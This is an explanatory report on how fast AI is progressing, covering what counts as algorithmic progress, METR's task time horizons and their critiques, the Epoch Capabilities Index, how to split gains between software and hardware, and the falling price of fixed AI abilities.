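Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the phrase "algorithmic progress" covers several kinds of change that people should keep apart. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he distinguishes five:

- **Core learning algorithms**, such as architectures and training rules. Apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, he guesses these brought less than a tenfold gain between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.
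- **Methods for handling long texts**, which are probably very important, though he can't put a number on them.
- **Optimisations for particular hardware**, which reduce cost but have a ceiling. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
- **Better data**, including work by human experts and distillation.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't capture**, such as training on human feedback or the ability to handle images.

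Byrnes suspects that some estimates count hardware gains as software gains. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts utilization to 40%. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but the company has only kept its old efficiency on a larger number of chips. Anyone who multiplies that 1.5 by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice. Byrnes thinks this may help explain Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year, which would come to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

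Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat cost $73 about seven years later. The cost halved every nine months on average, and this is how he thinks it might break down:

| Source | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
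| Hardware-specific optimisations | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 600-fold |

He chose most of these factors so that they multiply to the right total, so the table shows only that his account is possible. He also says he has never trained a language model. But his low estimate for learning algorithms agrees with the 3.7-fold gain from recipes that Patel and Han later measured separately.

### Where reasoning training fits

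The largest recent change in method, reasoning training, is hard to assign to a single cause. The model works through problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024.

Ho and Berg's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They estimated how much compute GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed in its main training to match o1's scores. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as it used. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10.

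About half of the gain in Anthropic's models came from training and the other half from longer reasoning before each answer. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and models improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

Reasoning training is a new method, and Millidge accepts it as one of the few real algorithmic advances of recent years. It also depends on data, since it requires many problems with checkable answers. It probably depends on scale too, because the training reinforces correct solutions and the model must be able to find some. The method might have achieved almost nothing with a model as weak as GPT-2. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with compute but knows of no experiment that settles this.

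### How many new ideas, and how often?

Lists of the main ideas behind modern AI are short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* has six entries: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* has four breakthroughs, in 2012, 2017, 2022 and 2024. Neither list includes the Chinchilla recipe, the second-largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting.

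Both lists include four major advances since 2010. The gaps between advances vary. On the Freethink list they are five, five and two years, while the longer list has a gap of 43 years between 1967 and 2010. The last gap on the Freethink list is the shortest, but three gaps are too few to establish a trend, and people who write such lists may give recent events too much weight.

Even the number of new ideas is disputed. The Freethink essay argues that the methods behind all four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough let developers train models on a new source of data: labelled photographs, the web, human ratings and automatic checkers. It also suggests that without Transformers, developers might have settled for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues' results count against this, since at the scale of 2023 an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute as a Transformer.

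Between the major advances, developers made more frequent gains through many small refinements and continual improvements to their data. But much of the smoothness in the long-run curve may come from the steady growth of training compute, which increased the Transformer's advantage over older networks every year without requiring new ideas.

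## Have the abilities of AI systems grown exponentially?

How fast the best AI systems are becoming more capable has to be measured separately from falling compute requirements, and the two best-known measures seem to disagree. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, has doubled every few months. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen in a roughly straight line that became steeper in 2024. The two measures track many of the same models, and much of the apparent conflict comes from how each converts test results into a number.

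### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They worked in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
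2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate where no reliable timing exists.
3. They ran 13 AI models on the same tasks and recorded how often each one succeeded.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

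The curve is the logistic one that also appears in Elo ratings and the ECI:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. The table gives the predictions for a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6.

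| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in real models.

People often misread these numbers. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and when METR ran it on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long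 task also has to be hard to split up, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### Seven months, then less than four

In early 2025 the best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that doubles faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a definite date.

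METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measurements using 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this drop to the change in tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising them for later ones made the curve steeper, even though the models themselves were the same.

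By then the tests had few tasks long enough to show where the best models would start to fail. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and had estimated the times for the rest. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

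Analysis choices also started to matter more. In March METR reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the original task set, about 110 in a later version of the 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and 121 in the January revision.

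METR replaced the saturated tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In the same update, models did worse on open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

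| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

By the strict definition, the record as a whole is not exponential, because the doubling time has shortened. It looks more like slow exponential growth until about 2023 and faster exponential growth since. The November rate is slower than the January estimate for models since 2024, but this is poor evidence of a slowdown, because METR based the January estimate on few models and the task sets differ. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, predicted that the pace would slow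 in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in reasoning models) and had less room to increase it. There was no clear sign of this by November.

The 27-hour figure can't simply be added to the older series. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice what METR found when it measured models on the same tasks. The figure does offer a rough check on one forecast. In January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her original forecast now looks quite good, at least for public models.

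### The straight line on Epoch's index

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had a record ECI score of 174. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four well-known models show the rough trend.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
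| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 19 |

Four models are too few to estimate a slope properly, and the first gap probably makes the early trend look flatter than it was. But the last two gaps are almost the same size and cover almost the same length of time, which is consistent with a straight line. Epoch AI also finds faster improvement since 2024. One of its analyses dates the change to April 2024, while Bogaart and colleagues link it to the arrival of reasoning models late that year.

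Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models that came before GPT-6 Astra, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this result is a single data point. The public record also leaves out unreleased models, and METR's study of Anthropic found a larger acceleration, roughly twofold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Both records show that progress sped up in about 2024, when the index began to rise faster and the doubling time of the time horizon became shorter.

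### Why one record gives both a curve and a line

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points, and the time horizon on the January 2026 tasks rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is about six doublings. Each doubling therefore corresponded to about four index points. If that ratio stayed constant, a model series that gained 20 points a year would double its time horizon five times a year. Its index score would rise linearly while its time horizon grew exponentially, just as a steady rise in Elo rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

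This is why the exponential curve is weak evidence that intelligence itself grows exponentially. Lewis argues that human completion times grow exponentially with difficulty, so the curve's shape may come from the tasks and not the AI. Suppose each step up in difficulty makes a programming task take people twice as long. If AI models climb one step every four months, they improve at a steady pace, but their time horizon doubles every four months.

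METR's formula makes a version of this assumption. It uses the logarithm of task length, so it treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data, rather than assuming, how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rose. Outside that range, it rose roughly in line with the logarithm, as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

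One possible reason is that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that this took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes. A ten-minute task may therefore be only slightly harder than a three-minute one.

The leading models crossed this easy stretch at about the time the trend appeared to speed up. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore be an effect of the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, though, because the fast growth continued above 30 minutes. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

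Fithian's result also suggests that extrapolating from the index to the time horizon is risky. At four points per doubling, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would have meant six more doublings, or a horizon of more than 200 hours. The longest horizon in METR's November update was 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the task sets differ, but a points-per-doubling rate that includes the easy stretch is likely to overestimate the horizons of later models.

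There is still an argument that the curve describes AI itself. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The table shows how many steps a model could complete half the time if a task were a chain of steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruined it.

| Chance of a fatal mistake per step | Chance of getting a step right | Steps completed half the time |
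|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 |
| 0.125% | 99.875% | 554 |

Every time the error rate halves, the horizon doubles. Error rates have a true zero, so a model that halved its error rate every four months would be improving exponentially, regardless of how human time relates to difficulty.

But real models don't quite behave like this. If they made random mistakes at a constant rate, their 80% horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon, but it is actually about a fifth. A model would also have similar odds of success on all tasks of the same length, but GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of about two hours and always failed at others. Some of its failures must have come from things it couldn't do, and making fewer random mistakes wouldn't fix those. So reliability explains part of the curve, and the rest depends on which abilities models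 gain and how long people take on the tasks that need them.

The most defensible claim is therefore only that the length of checkable software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially. This growth matters even if Lewis is right, because a company deciding what to delegate cares whether a model can finish an hour's job or a day's. But it doesn't follow that a model with an eight-hour horizon is eight times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

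### Clean tasks and slow humans

Nathan Witkin doubts even the narrow claim. In *Against the METR graph*, he argues that the tasks are unrealistic, that the human times are unreliable, and that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed many of the ways their tasks differ from real work. A computer scores every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other people or AI agents, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the environment changes little unless the model acts on it. They rated the tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result.

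The trend matters more for growth than the level of performance, though. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved similarly over time on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. But a computer can score even the messier tasks, so progress on ordinary work could still be slower. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

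Witkin's objections to the human times are more specific:

- METR had about three successful timings per task, and recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks.
- It paid them by the hour. There were bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the largest one, so most people could earn more by working slowly.
- The people timed were often unfamiliar with the work. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.
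- About a third of the tasks in the main collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

METR accepts that an experienced employee would be faster, and says its times are for someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced professional does in a day. METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before publication.

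Supporters of the graph often reply that such errors don't affect the growth rate. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is five times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. People who know a field well might save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a five-hour one, so the times for long tasks would be the most inflated.

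In the January 2026 data, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, 32 months later, doubling about every five months. If the 3.5 minutes is right but the 320 minutes is a fivefold overestimate and should be 64, the doubling time becomes about eight months. The horizon would still have grown 18-fold in under three years. For growth to be linear, the overestimates would have to grow almost as fast as the measured task lengths.

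An independent reanalysis supports the growth rate more than the individual horizons. METR had treated each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of timings, failed attempts and tasks nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Witkin's similar worry about uneven errors also remains open.

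METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to tasks outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, although the data for many of these benchmarks are less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. No single task length therefore describes what AI can do, even if many of the separate horizons are growing exponentially.

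### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons with figures from inside AI companies. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and from the model card, or technical description, of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Naam argues that they show AI to be far less capable than METR's graph and the forecasts built on it imply.

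Naam compared 80% time horizons. He used recent models' ECI scores to estimate the horizons METR's method would give, and these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. When he extrapolated the trend for the best models to 1 September, he got 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

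Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, while the 27 hours that METR measured in November is the longest 50% horizon among public models. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's result implies an 80% horizon of roughly five and a half hours, which is about 27 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times. That gap is still very large, but it is a fairer measure of how METR's tests differ from OpenAI's work.

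The 80% threshold also widens the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Their 50% horizon must therefore be around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Uneven ability can explain why agents have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes but a 50% horizon of over two hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). If a fifth of a company's tasks were of kinds that its agents couldn't do at all, however short, the agents could reach 80% only by never failing at the rest. Their 80% horizon would then be close to zero, even if they could do week-long tasks of other kinds. Naam's essay discusses a related objection, that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

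It also matters what counts as doing a task. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction, and the description covers what it can do rather than what it does reliably, so an agent can meet that standard and still fail at many short tasks.

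Even so, Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long a model can safely work alone. He points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark the result. Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

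However, a gap of any size is compatible with exponential growth. If horizons in real work were always a hundredth of METR's, they would double just as often. Naam's finding that the gap is widening is a more serious challenge. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, ability in everyday research either grows exponentially at a slower rate or doesn't grow exponentially at all. Four months is too short to tell, because at METR's latest rate a horizon should only slightly more than double in that time, and a change in the kinds of task researchers give their agents could hide a difference of that size.

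## How much of the improvement is due to software rather than hardware?

Better software has probably contributed about half of the recent growth in effective compute. Most of the other half came from companies spending more on chips, and only a small part from better chips. It is harder to divide the gains in ability between software and hardware, because better software makes extra hardware more useful, and vice versa.

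### Chips, spending and software

A developer can get more effective compute from chips that do more calculation per dollar, from a bigger budget, or from better software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that each year calculation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, budgets by 2.5 and software efficiency by 3. These factors multiply. If a company's budget bought 100 units of computation last year, the same money buys 150 with this year's chips. A budget 2.5 times as large buys 375, and software that needs a third of the compute lets those 375 units do what would have taken 1,125 with last year's software.

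| Input | Growth per year | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% |
| Spending | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Software | 3-fold | 45% |
| Total | 11.25-fold | 100% |

Genewein and colleagues round the total down to tenfold and warn that the errors in the three estimates compound. The software estimate is the least certain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software improves threefold a year, it accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute. Its share is 59% at Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, and 30% at twofold, the bottom of his range.

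Growth in training compute is easier to break down, and most of it comes from higher spending rather than better chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold, with spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, a company with a constant budget would have had 11 times as much compute after six years, whereas training compute grew about 10,000-fold after 2020.

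So Moore's law, even in the loose sense of cheaper computing, explains little of the growth in training compute. This weakens the simple argument from hardware to intelligence, because budgets can't keep growing the way chip performance did. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Three more triplings would take it to $1.35 trillion a year. Anthropic's spending has risen even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

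Two other sources of growth also have limits. Developers have been running their chips for longer on each model, increasing training time about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this longer training, but expects training time to stop growing in around 2027, when the longest runs reach nine months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't keep doing once they have most of them. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

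### Sharing out the credit at the frontier

Effective compute is an input, so a 45% share of it need not mean a 45% share of the improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* divided the improvement using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among the people who produced it. The method adds the factors one at a time, records how much each one improves the result, and averages over every possible order.

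The time leap experiment on SAT solvers is a convenient example, since new hardware and new software together added 138 solved problems.

| Order | Gain from hardware | Gain from software |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware first | 27 | 111 |
| Software first | 97 | 41 |
| Average | 62 | 76 |

Whichever factor is counted second gets more credit, because its share includes the benefit of the two working together. Averaging over both orders splits that benefit evenly, so software gets 55% of the total gain and hardware 45%. The even split is a rule for treating both factors fairly, and it doesn't show which of them caused the shared part.

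For pairs of language models, the researchers used their fitted formula to divide the fall in prediction error from one model to the other among four factors: larger models, more training text, more efficient use of model size and more efficient use of text. The first two count as compute, and the last two count as algorithms. The four factors can be added in 24 orders.

| Models compared | More compute | Better algorithms |
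|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network and 2016 LSTM | 59% | 41% |
| 2012 recurrent network and GPT-2 | 75% | 25% |
| 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| 2018 Transformer and GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The algorithms' share was smaller in later comparisons, but the researchers found no sign that software progress had slowed after the Transformer. They think the share more likely fell because companies began to increase compute much faster in about 2018. When Erdil and Besiroglu applied the same method to image recognition, algorithms accounted for a larger share of the gains, 25% to 70%.

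The percentages for language models are less certain than they look. Developers adopted new methods and bought more compute at the same time, so the data contain few cases of one changing without the other. Some of the best innovations also work better at larger scale, and the researchers note that the Transformer may have made it easier to turn extra compute into better results. Crediting those results to compute would understate the Transformer's contribution. The newest models in the comparison date from 2021.

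Since then the sources of improvement have changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting models do more computation as they answer. That extra computation also requires hardware, and users pay for it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared how fast test scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of running each model, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With running cost held fixed, scores rose about half as fast on graduate-level science questions and 15% more slowly on competition mathematics.

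Roughly half of the apparent progress on the science test was associated with more expensive answers. Even the other half isn't all software, since a fixed budget buys more computation each year. But the result depends on which models are in the sample. When Gundlach and colleagues used only the seven models that had set a new record on the test, adjusting for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time, especially since cost rose over time.

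### Would software keep improving if compute stopped growing so fast?

Multiplying growth rates treats software progress as something that would continue at the same pace whatever happened to hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model, researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and the compute available for experiments sets the pace. Over time, this gives

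growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, slower growth in compute reduces both the size of its models and the rate at which its software improves.

Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the observation that OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. It follows that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the horizon has been doubling every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double every 14 months.

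They applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. If the old trend continued, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because models would reach it later and more of the progress would fall in the slow period.

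If this is right, software might account for half of the growth in effective compute in any given year, yet nearly all of the growth would ultimately depend on hardware, because companies would be using hardware to find the software improvements.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its predictions on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the software is the same and only the compute differs. Within each family, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by a similar factor, as predicted, with some levelling off among the largest models. (For Qwen, they estimated the horizons from other benchmarks.) Because software was held fixed, this check doesn't test the more important assumption that software progress needs growing compute. If human researchers or AI systems can make up for scarce experiments, a slowdown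 in compute growth would slow progress less than the model predicts. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out, by assumption, any takeoff driven by software alone.

More recent data don't fit the model well. METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, half the figure Whitfill and colleagues started from, so their rule implies that the growth rate of compute should have roughly doubled. But Epoch AI still describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single fivefold rate. The rule covers all the compute a company uses for research, which might have grown faster, but the comparison suggests that something other than the quantity of compute has been speeding up progress.

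### Exponential computing, linear gains

Hardware has had to grow exponentially partly because each additional unit of computing power improves performance so little. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of performance and computing power in five fields, some going back to the 1950s. In each field, a tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, regardless of how much computing power was already in use.

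| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success up 43 percentage points | 85% |

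The American weather agency's computing power, for example, grew by about half each year between 1972 and 2017, a total increase of roughly 100-million-fold. Over the same period, the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0.

The high percentages in the last column don't show that hardware contributed far more than software. Software improved over the same years, and a calculation that includes only computing power credits it with whatever improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues describe the contribution as that of computing power and, implicitly, of the algorithms needed to use it. In chess, they attribute only 12% of the improvement to everything else. Yet they also cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Two years later,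 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in a game. For protein folding, they had only five data points, including AlphaFold 1 and 2, which differ in method as well as in computing power.

The pattern of diminishing returns is better supported than the percentages, but whether it applies to intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains in Elo ratings. Because a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four, the odds grew exponentially, though more slowly than computing power. The weather result is harder to restate as exponential improvement, because forecasting error has a natural unit and a true zero, and halving it took 45 years of exponential growth in computing.

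Measures of general AI ability show the same split. Within a family of models, each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points on Epoch's index but multiplies the time horizon by roughly the same factor. Genewein and colleagues conclude that continued exponential growth in effective compute might produce anything from linear to exponential growth in frontier capabilities.

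Software progress also has diminishing returns if it works by reducing the compute needed for a given result. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute about every two years. That would add about 115 Elo points a year in chess and improve three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree every two years. Exponential improvement in the software would therefore produce slow, linear improvement in the forecasts.

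### The falling price of a fixed ability

Prices offer another way to separate software from hardware. They mostly reflect the cost of running a model, whereas the eight-month halving time and similar estimates concern the compute needed to train one. Prices are also public, while companies seldom disclose how much compute they use.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured how fast the price of a given level of performance has fallen since 2023. He used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each one he fixed a score, found the lowest price of reaching it at successive dates, and calculated how fast that price fell. On average it fell 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year.

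*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives an example. In January 2025, a newly released OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

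This example is faster than average because prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level. The price of a given score at first drops 66% a quarter, halving about every two months. Two years later it drops 32% a quarter and takes more than five months to halve. The price of any one ability therefore doesn't fall at a constant rate, as a strict exponential would. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from losing that premium rather than from better technology. A reader commenting on the summary also cautioned that investors are subsidising the prices by covering AI companies' losses.

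Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on the market, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted tokens because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive to use. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell among the most cost-efficient models. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on prices per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

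To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models. Any company can download and host these, so hosts compete to offer the same model and have little room for a large profit margin. To remove the effect of hardware, they divided the result by the yearly improvement in chips, based on a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given amount of computing.

| | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics |
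|---|---|---|
| Total yearly fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Remainder, credited to software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

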